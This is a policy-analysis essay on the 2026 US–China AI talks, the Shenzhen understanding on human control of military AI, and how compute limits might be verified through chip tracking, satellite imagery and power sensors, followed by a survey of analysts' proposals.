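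An agreement that required governments to report incidents by a deadline, with consequences for not reporting, would be much more demanding than the one announced in September. Each government would have to reveal its own companies' failures to a rival. The two sides would first have to agree on who decides whether an incident is serious. Huxiu identifies this as the main unsettled question, because China doesn't want the United States to set the threshold alone.

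Bessent's plans for the November round only partly matched the Chinese list. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither subject.

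It is unclear whether the November round took place. According to EconoTimes, the governments had still not announced a date by 17 November. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Chinese magazine Caixin published Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), with a caption that still described the round as scheduled for November. Officials may have talked privately on the sidelines of the summit. But missing the second meeting, or holding it without announcing it, would be a weak start to the dialogue.

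### Shenzhen and the new chip controls

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne.

The Chinese account does not confirm this. On this point, the Xinhua report by Yang and Wang gives only Xi's general view that AI must stay under human control, which he had also expressed in Washington two months earlier. China may have left an oral understanding out of its account, or Bessent may have described a remark that both leaders nodded at as an agreement. A joint text would settle the matter, but the two governments have not published one.

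Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement would leave its most important word, "major", undefined. A drone strike on a single truck is presumably not a major military action, and an attack on an aircraft carrier presumably is, but most uses of autonomous weapons would fall between the two. The United States would also have little to change, because since 2012 the Pentagon has required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons.

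Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said afterwards that remote access had been "curtailed". Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, and they had ordered it in small numbers while China built up its own chip industry.

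The restrictions did not stop the summit. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, and on 16 November a reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the meeting. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, criticised closed and exclusive groups but said the two sides were in contact about the summit (China News Service, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, "Foreign Ministry: the two sides are in contact about the leaders' meeting"). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes Trump and Xi holding hands and hugging briefly.

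The 2026 accords were easier to reach partly because both governments had kept chips out of the AI talks. Greer said chip export controls were not discussed at the Beijing summit, according to CSIS, and were not on the September agenda, according to Huxiu. In Geneva, by contrast, the Chinese delegation had objected to the controls. The naval officers who reviewed the Incidents at Sea Agreement also kept a contentious issue, Afghanistan, out of their talks.

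Chip controls are the strongest limits either country currently places on the other's AI, and they became tighter two months after the September accord. This is some evidence against the building-block theory, but it is not strong, because the controls might have been even tighter without the dialogue, and two months is a short time for an effect to appear.

### Did the earlier agreements help to bring about the later ones?

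The best evidence for the building-block theory is that the subject changed from nuclear weapons in Lima to major military actions in Shenzhen. A government that had accepted human control over one kind of military decision might find it easier to accept it for others.

There is little sign, however, that anyone in 2026 relied on the agreements of 2023 and 2024. The two governments did not mention Geneva or Lima in the AI passages they published in September, and Bessent did not mention Lima in his reported remarks about Shenzhen.

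The people and channels changed almost completely. The American lead passed from the National Security Council and the State Department to the Treasury under Scott Bessent, and the Chinese lead passed from the Foreign Ministry to He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs trade talks. Xi is the only senior figure who took part throughout. The trade channel was the more useful one to build on, because Bessent and He already knew each other and met often.

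The commitments also became broader without becoming much more demanding. None of them provides for verification or requires either country to stop anything it is known to be doing. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so the United States was not seeking stricter terms.

The steps within 2026 are more closely connected. The September dialogue carried out what the leaders had agreed in May, with the same people in charge. In early November Bessent put human judgment on the dialogue's agenda, and nine days later, according to the American account, the presidents reached an understanding on it. The May agreement was only an agreement to hold the September talks, so counting them as two successive accords would exaggerate the progress. The sequence could still be a small accord leading to a larger one within months,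 but if the dialogue did not meet in November, it could only have helped prepare the Shenzhen understanding by giving Bessent a subject to raise.

### AI incidents as a common cause

Events in 2026 gave both governments reasons to talk that were unrelated to earlier accords. That spring, the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, an AI model with formidable cyber capabilities. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society thinks this helped create momentum for AI talks just before the Beijing summit. Lee writes in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype. They then began to worry that American companies would withhold such models from China while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed to them. Bessent also cited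 Mythos in the interview where he announced that the two countries would discuss guardrails.

A second event nearly led to a military confrontation. According to a CNN report retold by Huxiu, that spring American special operations analysts used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

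CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks and eight days before the accord. A Huxiu article suggests that the ship incident led to the channel, but acknowledges that neither government has connected them. CNN's report can't explain the dialogue, which the leaders had agreed to in May and scheduled by July, but it could have made the channel more urgent. American officials presumably knew of the incident months before CNN did, so it may have influenced them earlier. If the Chinese foreign ministry was telling the truth, the incident can't have influenced Beijing until the last few days before the accord.

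There were also many smaller incidents. Huxiu cites a Stanford count of 362 AI safety incidents in 2025, 55 per cent more than the year before. A British organisation recorded 306 cases of AI systems slipping out of control in July 2026. Such counts rise partly because more people use AI and report its failures, but the incidents regularly gave officials on both sides new examples of those failures.

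Incidents alone do not lead rivals to negotiate. According to CSIS, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers affiliated with China had used AI to attack 30 organisations with little human help. No government talks on AI followed for ten months. The hacking set the two countries against each other, whereas a model that could help criminals attack either country gave them a shared problem. By May 2026 they also had a trade truce to protect and needed to produce results at a series of summits.

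A shared danger and better relations could therefore have produced the 2026 accords even if Biden and Xi had never discussed AI. Lima may still have made a small difference. Xi had already publicly accepted human control over nuclear decisions, which would have made it easier for him to agree when Trump raised military decisions in general. The case for Lima's influence would be stronger if China published the Shenzhen understanding in its own words and traced it to 2024.

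## Whether AI can be limited by gradual agreements

None of the US–China agreements on AI lets either government check what the other is doing. Many people doubt that a long series of small agreements would change this. They argue that inspectors would see secrets, civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and private companies build most of it.

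### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare because countries refuse the inspections that could remove the fear of cheating. They refuse because inspectors who come to count missiles also learn how to attack the base. For an agreement to work, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

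A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements can conflict. A secret weapons programme costs a country 1 a year and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding each year. Success is worth 20, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3. The country loses the agreement, which is worth 5 to it, if inspectors find the unfinished programme or if the programme succeeds, since the new weapon then becomes known. If *d* is the chance that inspectors find an unfinished programme, the expected loss is 5 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*), which exceeds the gain only when *d* is above 50 per cent.

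Suppose the country will accept inspections with up to a 60 per cent chance of detecting the programme, because anything more intrusive would expose its air defences. An agreement is then possible. But if the programme's yearly chance of success were 25 per cent, inspectors would need a 73 per cent chance of finding it, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. Weapons that a country can develop quickly need closer monitoring, which suggests that limits on AI would be hard to agree on.

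Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Iraq's fear that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which their spies could count. Satellites later made SALT possible in a similar way.

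The trade-off is milder for some limits than for others. Countries produce the material for nuclear bombs slowly, in a few large plants, but they could assemble the bombs at many military bases. A ban on producing the material therefore needs far fewer inspections than a ban on assembling the bombs. Inspections also reveal less at a civilian site than at a military one.

Most large data centres are civilian, but many may also run military or intelligence work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. While checking the declarations, an inspector might learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power and how a leading company organises its research. Better analysis increases this risk because it can extract secrets from records that look harmless. A government that fears such exposure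 will hand over less data, which makes its rival less certain and more likely to demand access.

Daley's partial remedy is equipment that reports only whether a country has kept the rule and lets that country check what information leaves the building. Nuclear arms control provides a precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty measured the neutrons that warheads gave off to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has yet shown that similar equipment would protect a data centre's secrets from a determined government.

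Vaynman also offers a reason to doubt that light monitoring leads to intensive monitoring. In a 2026 book, she argues that rivals that had relied on informal understandings sign lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a risk on intensive verification. If the United States and China expect deception, any verified limits they agree to may not develop from unverified ones.

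### How inspectors could check a limit on computing power

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than software. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must check both that known data centres are doing only what their owners declare and that no large data centres are hidden. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed.

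| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and registries | Who owns most chips | Trade data usable now; a full registry needs engineering work | Misses smuggled chips and some already sold |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Usable now | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| On-site inspection | Whether chips are present and switched on | Usable now | Needs many staff and may expose secrets |
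| Power sensors and network taps | Undeclared training at a known site | Laboratory tests and designs | Owners may find ways to deceive them |
| On-chip records | How much computing a chip has done, and on what | Years of research needed | Both countries must trust the chip |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false declarations | Usable now | Depends on how loyal staff are to the cheats |

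Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite data that already trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to particular companies. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. These totals are estimates based on financial reports and analysts, because chip makers often don't publish exact sales (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*).

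Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says in *Data Insights* that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Satellites can find a data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it uses around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a government might be able to hide even a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

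Some proposed limits on AI training are very low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. At ordinary efficiency, 10,000 H100s would reach the banned level in about three days. A cluster of 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, would take about a month. A higher limit would be easier to verify but would allow more powerful models.

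Known data centres are easier to monitor. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart think the two sides could jointly monitor the entrances within two years, so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. The START nuclear treaty used similar monitoring at missile factories. Inspectors could also check where a chip is by timing its replies to signals from several servers, since no signal can travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

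A chip's power supply current can help show whether it is doing permitted work, which its location cannot. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current during normal, permitted work. The system then flagged readings that differed. It caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted tasks, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

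The result is promising, but the test used a single chip and a very small model. At the rate seen in the test, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An owner could also deceive the sensor by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded what they took to be the normal signal. When training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the system completely missed one kind of disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

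Network taps would record the data moving in and out of a cluster instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recording device that both sides could trust, but the device is still only a design. Records kept by the chips could be more precise. Nvidia chips already count their calculations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner might be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. China would also have to trust records from chips that American companies design.

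Whistleblowers can expose violations without any new technology, and defectors have revealed secret weapons programmes before. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed much of Iraq's biological weapons programme, and an earlier defector revealed the Soviet one. But both programmes had been hidden for years by then, so a government could not count on a whistleblower to warn it in time.

### Why human control is harder to check

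These methods would do little to verify the human-control affirmation or the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen. A drone that waits for a person to approve its target can look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be a software setting that soldiers could change minutes after an inspector left. Counting chips would not help either, because Baker and colleagues describe methods for thousands of chips running for months, and they note that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military uses.

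An inspector would therefore need to examine the software that selects targets or supports nuclear commanders, which militaries are especially reluctant to show rivals. Even full access might not establish whether a human controls the decision. An officer who has three seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer has technically taken part in the decision, but it is doubtful that the officer controlled it.

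Promises about behaviour that the other side can see would be easier to check. For example, the two governments could forbid uncrewed aircraft from flying within a set distance of each other's warships, whatever software the aircraft use. Crews could photograph violations, as they did under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. However, nobody would discover a violation until it had happened.

### Missiles, biology and AI

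Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why some weapons are harder to limit than others. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, who distinguish two factors. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much inspection an agreement needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspection could expose.

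| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits that satellites could check, later with inspections | Warships and tanks: limits with few or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear material: limits with intensive inspections | Modern biotechnology, cyber weapons and drones: almost no effective limits |

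AI is more like biotechnology than like missile silos, which are large, stay in one place and have no civilian purpose. A fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting the factory around it could reveal trade secrets. Similarly, the same AI model could plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and inspections could reveal secrets because companies and armed forces are adopting AI for a growing range of tasks. On this evidence, AI belongs with the technologies that governments have almost always failed to limit.

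Training clusters are a partial exception. Like missile silos, they are large and fixed, although an observer can't tell from outside whether a cluster is training a commercial model or a military one. A limit on all training above a certain size would remove the need to tell them apart, but both countries would have to give up large commercial models as well as military ones.

A technology can also become easier to limit. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme as for its missile forces. Washington therefore asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. Satellites became harder to limit, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage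 it. AI might become easier to limit if armed forces trained their models in separate data centres, but they currently have good reasons to use commercial ones.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention shows that wide civilian use of a technology does not always prevent inspections. Chemicals are used throughout the economy, and companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets, but governments still agreed to inspections of chemical plants. It helped that few armed forces depended on chemical weapons by then, whereas the United States and China both expect to depend heavily on AI.

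### Nine years then and now

The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to get from the hotline and test ban to SALT I. In that time, Soviet land-based missiles increased roughly sixteenfold, and American ones less than tripled. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in nine years.

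Growth may well slow before then. Epoch AI estimates that sales of computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Even so, a gradual process would have to cope with very large changes. In the six-step trust example, the two countries needed six successful accords before they could risk a large one. If they completed one accord a year and growth continued at its present rate, sales of computing power would be about 250 times larger by the end.

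AI use and efficiency are rising along with computing power. According to Epoch AI, 4 per cent of new mathematics papers on a leading preprint site acknowledged using AI in April 2026, and 25 per cent did by August. Developers also get more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task.

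A limit based on computing power can therefore become obsolete even if everyone complies with it. Some models also improve when given more time to work on a question, without any new training. Ansari notes that companies have trained fairly small models across continents over ordinary internet connections, so a large training run may not always need one conspicuous building.

But arms control can take less than nine years. The SALT talks themselves lasted two and a half years, and Gorbachev reached the INF Treaty quickly without a series of smaller agreements on the same missiles. Rapid progress in AI is therefore a stronger objection to gradual agreements than to arms control in general.

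### Promises that a shift in power can break

Speed also affects whether promises are believable. Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, have studied why rivals may fail to agree even when they know each other's intentions. A country that expects to become much stronger can't easily convince its rival that it will still honour the current terms once it does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that countries A and B share benefits worth 100 a year for five years. If A started a conflict now, whether a war or an all-out arms race, A would get 50 a year, B would get 30, and the rest would be wasted. Both would do better by dividing the benefits 60 to 40. But next year B will make a breakthrough that would let it get 70 a year through conflict. From then on, B will not accept less than 70, so A can expect at most 30.

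Even if B gave A everything in the first year, A would receive only 100 + (4 × 30) = 220 over the five years, compared with 250 from acting now. A therefore starts the conflict, even though B would promise to keep a 60–40 split. If the breakthrough let B win only 40 a year, A could expect up to 60 and an agreement would be possible. The shift in power prevents agreement because it is large and sudden, and a small shift need not do so.

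An agreement can solve this problem if it prevents the shift. Coe and Vaynman show that when inspection exposes no other secrets, rivals can always make a deal, however quickly a cheat could gain power. With good enough monitoring, A would see the breakthrough coming and could respond as quickly as it could without an agreement. But this applies only to agreements that restrain the programme. The incident channel restrains neither country's programme, so it doesn't make promises about later limits more believable.

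Uncertainty about who will lead could make both countries more willing to agree. Daley thinks advance warning of large training runs would appeal to both if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be permanent would have little reason to give warning.

### Companies and open-weight models

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, whereas private companies own most AI equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The company that owns a data centre may not be the one using it. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

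To keep an agreement, the US government would therefore need laws requiring companies to declare their training runs, keep records and admit inspectors, because orders to its own officials would not be enough. The companies could lobby against these laws or challenge them in court. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, though critics such as Dodge and Hochberg doubt that it would use this power to enforce a treaty.

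Private ownership also has advantages for arms control. Five companies are easier to regulate than five hundred, and cloud providers already record which customers use which chips for billing. The chemical and nuclear industries have long accepted international inspections. AI companies might welcome rules that stopped their competitors from cutting corners on safety, but they would still object to showing inspectors how they train their models.

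Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about six or seven months behind the best closed models. A limit that covered only closed models might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous cyber capability by little more than half a year.

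Governments can't recall a model after people have copied it. They could restrict future releases, but China would probably give up more than the United States, since its companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. Developers in other countries could also keep publishing unless their governments joined the agreement.

A limit on large training runs would cover open-weight models too, because their developers also need large clusters. But Ansari points out that developers can improve a model that is already public, or use it to train another, with much less computing power than it took to create the original. An agreement between two governments could therefore slow the arrival of new capabilities, but it would do little about those already in circulation.

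### What makes AI easier to limit

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, if necessary, halt production. Secret factories for such chips are unlikely for some years because they would have to be large and complex.

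The United States already uses the concentration of chip-making to deny China chips, so Beijing may see a tracking system as another American export control. Beijing would find the system more acceptable if China could buy better chips in return for letting inspectors monitor them. That offer will become less attractive as China's own chip industry improves. Ansari warns that the opportunity to use this concentration may pass in about the time it takes to develop secure on-chip records.

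Computing power also suits Schelling's idea of exchanging concessions in instalments. Each country could place 10,000 chips under joint monitoring, then another 10,000, and stop if the other did not do the same. A country can switch a data centre back on if an agreement fails, which makes each step less risky. But this also makes the agreement easier to leave, whereas the missiles that the INF Treaty abolished would have taken years to replace.

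Both countries also want to prevent accidents and keep powerful models away from criminals, which helped produce the 2026 accords. This shared interest is a good reason to exchange warnings and perhaps to protect models from theft, but a weaker reason to limit their own military AI, because a government can fear what criminals would do with a model while trusting itself to use it safely.

Cooperation against criminals could still help with verification. If officials regularly investigated incidents together, they might agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities or trace an attack to a particular system. Daley points to the scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, starting long before governments agreed to the 1996 test ban that used those methods. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of joint testing and revision.

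Governments could also write rules that are easy to update. The parties to the Montreal Protocol changed limits on ozone-depleting chemicals without negotiating a new treaty, and officials could do the same with a limit on calculations or chips, reviewing it every six months. The European Union's AI law already allows regulators to change its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, although it has no formula for doing so automatically. Between rivals, each review could become a new negotiation in which the country that benefits from the old limit refuses to change it. The two countries could reduce this risk by agreeing that the limit will expire unless both renew it, but then either could end it by not renewing it.

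## What American and Chinese analysts propose

American and Chinese analysts have published many proposals for the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to hold in May 2026. Some would start with small steps and extend them. Others would keep the talks modest, press directly for verified limits, or refuse limits altogether. Each recommendation depends on a belief about what makes rivals cooperate.

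Nobody has negotiated AI arms control between the United States and China, so these analysts are predicting something outside their experience, although they are well informed and several have worked in government or spent years talking to the other side. They draw different lessons from the Geneva talks of May 2024. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology, based on China's complaints about chip controls. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, think better-matched delegations could have a useful exchange. Asia Society blames a lack of agencies with both technical skill and authority. Sullivan considers the meeting an important step, even though it produced no significant results.

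Many of the analysts also have a stake in what they propose. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS run an AI dialogue together. Dario Amodei, who wants AI companies to slow down, runs one of them, Anthropic. Michael Hochberg, who opposes AI arms control, has founded several semiconductor companies. These interests don't make the analysts wrong, but people who run dialogues are likely to recommend them. The analysts are more credible when they concede points that weaken their own case, as several do.

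### Starting small and extending

In a June 2026 report from Tsinghua's security studies centre (CISS), Sun Chenghao, a fellow there, proposes building on the human-control affirmation. The two governments would encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and take it to the United Nations. They could also extend it to other strategic weapons, once experts have discussed which ones in unofficial talks. Meanwhile, they would identify the risks of using AI at each step of nuclear command and agree on red lines. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and advises against rushing into detailed military talks.

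Sun's plan assumes that governments which accept a principle in an easy case will more readily accept it in harder ones. McGuire doubts this. McGuire writes that nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one" and sees no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen seems to support Sun's view, since it applies the principle of human involvement to military decisions in general. But McGuire would be right if the two governments kept widening the principle for years and neither military gave up a use of AI that it wanted.

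Qi Haotian, in the same Tsinghua report, explains why the deeper version would be difficult. AI is entering strategic systems at many points where people and machines work together, so the danger extends well beyond who makes the final decision. A government could keep its promise about that decision and still have commanders who base it on faulty AI analysis.

Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Xiao proposed narrow steps on 12 May 2026, including exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. Other analysts had suggested similar channels, so Xiao may not have influenced the decision, but Xiao was right that a step of this size was achievable.

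Chinese support for small steps comes with conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept risk assessments that the United States defines alone. Cai also warns against using AI security to justify restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. If Cai's views reflect official thinking, Beijing will resist any series of agreements that starts with incident reports and moves towards limits on open-source models.

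The Asia Society paper expects that at least one to two years of work would produce layers of arrangements rather than a single treaty. Technical bodies would compare tests of AI models, security and diplomatic officials would oversee this work, and the two governments would add a few confidence-building measures, starting with cyber and biological misuse. The paper suggests that misuse of AI for biological or nuclear weapons may be easier to discuss than cyber attacks, because Chinese hacking has made cyber issues so sensitive. The US Energy Department also has relevant experience, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

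The Asia Society paper accepts that mistrust is fundamental, but argues that even willing leaders cannot achieve much without capable agencies. Such agencies would probably help the two countries carry out an agreement, but the Cold War gives less reason to think they would make the countries want limits. The officers who reviewed the Incidents at Sea Agreement had expertise and authority, but their navies never moved on to naval arms control. The paper's argument would look weaker if Washington and Beijing both built competent testing agencies and cooperation still did not deepen.

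### Talking without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from the two countries to meet regularly to discuss how to test AI models and make them safer. The countries would not trade concessions, and the talks would exclude export controls, access to American models and pressure on China to restrict open-source releases. They cite the human-control affirmation as a model. In their account, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but each had its own reasons for the policy and would have followed it anyway.

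This comes close to saying that small agreements result from what governments already want. But MacCarthy and Schonander also say that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might eventually enter the dialogue, once gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. They therefore reject the building-block theory as a plan for the next round of talks but still hope it will apply to later ones. In a Tech Policy Press article he wrote alone and published the same day, MacCarthy was more ambitious, calling the dialogue an "off-ramp" from the two countries' escalating conflict over AI.

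Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did, and talks would help both learn how. Sheehan imagines a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, and thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Talks would also show each side how well the other understands a danger. Unlike Kydd's costly signals, they would reveal little about the other's intentions, but officials who can describe their tests in detail have probably at least thought about the problem.

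Sheehan's approach depends on governments and companies using what they learn. Experts in both countries may be able to recognise the same dangers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to Anthropic's. But the lab's work also suggests that Chinese researchers can make progress on testing without an official dialogue.

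A harder problem for Sheehan's approach is that a company may know how to make a model safer and still skip the work for fear of falling behind. If several rounds of talks led neither country to change a test or delay a release, that would show that better information is not enough. Sheehan admits that the approach may be insufficient, in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly.

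Beijing can see even talks that involve no bargaining as a threat. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

### Going straight to verified limits

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the fullest case for a large agreement soon. They think that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop large training runs and research towards such AI, possibly for decades.

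They argue that delay makes verification harder. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train an equally capable model by about two-thirds, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. Governments may also build secret data centres once they see how much is at stake. If somebody trains a dangerous model before an agreement is reached, the agreement will have to control how people use that model as well as how companies train new ones. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

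Scher and colleagues expect leaders to agree to a halt if they come to understand the danger. This prediction is still untested, because Trump and Xi have rejected a slowdown without accepting that the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe. It would be wrong if both leaders publicly accepted the danger and still refused to stop. New verification technology could weaken the argument for acting quickly by making limits easier to check in five years than they are now.

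They acknowledge that there is no political will for their agreement and describe a staged route towards it, beginning with confidence-building and transparency. They say past arms control developed in a similar way, although the INF Treaty did not follow a series of smaller agreements. Charlie Andrade, in China Focus, also thinks time is short, but argues for starting with a modest rule now. About two dozen organisations have the leading chips and models, Andrade writes, so such a rule could bind them today but might not in five years.

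*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes starting at home, with AI companies giving outside evaluators continuing access to their work, as Anthropic has promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says these steps need not happen strictly in order. The plan assumes that practices that let outsiders check American promises at home would also make an international agreement easier, but China has given no sign that it would admit similar evaluators.

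Amodei also says that pacing could preserve America's lead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think China will not sign an agreement that makes it permanently second, so they want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", presumably of China's AI development, to get a mutual deal. They assume that pressure can change what Beijing accepts. The 2015 cyber theft accord partly supports this, since China made its promise while facing sanctions, but the improvement lasted only a few years. They would be wrong if China faced a credible threat of throttling and still refused to negotiate.

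Chinese opinion on slowing AI development is mixed. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, some in China see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead. But *MAD problem* reports that Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI at an event at the US Capitol.

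Other American proposals would use the official dialogue to prepare for limits. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the two countries to write joint guidelines for managing very rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. The Center for American Progress wants the dialogue itself to cover the pace of AI development. Wagman's reason for preparing verification early is that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. However, this preparation might not matter if leaders had good verification tools and still preferred to compete.

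### Keeping the lead

McGuire wants an agreement with China eventually, but thinks the United States should first increase its lead in AI. Before the Beijing summit, McGuire estimated that lead at eight months. Tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. In McGuire's view, Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its promises because the United States could use its better AI to detect cheating.

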